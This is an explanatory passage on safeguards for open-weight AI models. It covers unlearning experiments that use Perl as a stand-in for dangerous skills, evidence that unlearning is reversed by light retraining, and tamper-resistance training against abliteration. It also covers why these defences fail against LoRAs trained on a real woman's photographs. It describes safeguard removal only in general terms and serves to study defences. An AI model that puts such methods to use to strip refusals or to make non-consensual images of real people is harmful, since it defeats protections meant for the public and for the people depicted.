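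The researchers used harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities. In one set of experiments, they tried to remove a model's skill in the programming language Perl without reducing its success rate in Python or Bash by more than 10 percentage points. In ten runs, they edited every layer of the model and monitored it so that they could stop in time. In eight of these, the damage to Bash exceeded the limit before they had removed enough Perl. The eight included all five runs in which they had explicitly trained the model to keep its Bash skills.

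The right moment to stop was hard to find. In one run, the share of Perl tasks the model could solve fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps. Narrower edits did less damage to other abilities, but the model quickly regained much of its Perl skill with further training. In experiments on facts, some models stopped giving the right answer but could still recognise it, so failing to give the answer didn't prove that the knowledge was gone.

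None of the methods met all the requirements. Perl is only a stand-in for a weapons skill, and larger models might behave differently. But Bengio and colleagues' general review of the research also found that people can reverse unlearning with little additional training.

Proud and Fram suggest that developers could instead direct what a model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate set of weights during training, then delete those weights before release. This might be as durable as filtering while letting developers decide later whether to remove the knowledge, but Proud and Fram have not yet tested it.

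### Making a model resist changes

The third approach is to train a model so that later attempts to remove its safeguards fail. The developer simulates such attempts and adjusts the weights until the attempts stop working. Some researchers also try to spread refusal across many parts of a model so that no single edit can suppress it.

These defences tend to work best against the kind of modification the developer anticipated. In one of Proud and Fram's experiments, a model trained to withstand abliteration kept between 89% and almost 100% of its refusals when abliterated, whereas models with ordinary refusal training lost all of theirs. The same training gave little protection against other ways of modifying the model. Such a defence might stop someone who knows only how to run a one-command tool, until the toolmaker adds another method.

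Tamper resistance can also reduce a model's general abilities. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration, reported some loss of general knowledge. If a model resisted every kind of training, nobody could adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, which would remove one of the main reasons to release the weights. The developer therefore has to block harmful changes while allowing useful ones that may look similar.

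Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". Of the three approaches, filtering has the best evidence behind it, but only for certain kinds of knowledge. Even a completely reliable method would protect only new models. Users can also switch to another developer's model, so the benefit depends on whether all developers of comparable models take the same precautions.

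### Why these measures help less with models of real people

Someone can make a LoRA of a particular woman by training an image model on a small set of photographs of her. The LoRA would work even if the original developer had removed every picture of her from its own training data. Those photographs are also easier to get than the specialist text needed to teach a model to help with a biological weapon, since many people's pictures are on social media.

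The LoRA also relies on the model's general ability to draw people in different clothes and poses, which ordinary users want. Removing that ability would ruin the model for illustrators, but if the developer keeps it, the LoRA's maker has most of what they need.

Developers can filter sexual images out of the training data, which makes a model worse at producing pornography. But users can restore that ability with an add-on and combine it with a LoRA of a particular person. Filtering could still deter people who don't know how to do this. It would also make the model less useful to adults who create lawful erotic art.

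Tamper resistance, a defence built into the model's weights, couldn't block non-consensual training on a person's photographs while allowing consensual training. A woman who trains a LoRA on her own photographs to make an avatar uses the same kind of data and method as a stranger who targets her, and the photographs don't show whether she agreed. A developer could try to block training on any face, but would then lose the users who want portraits of themselves.
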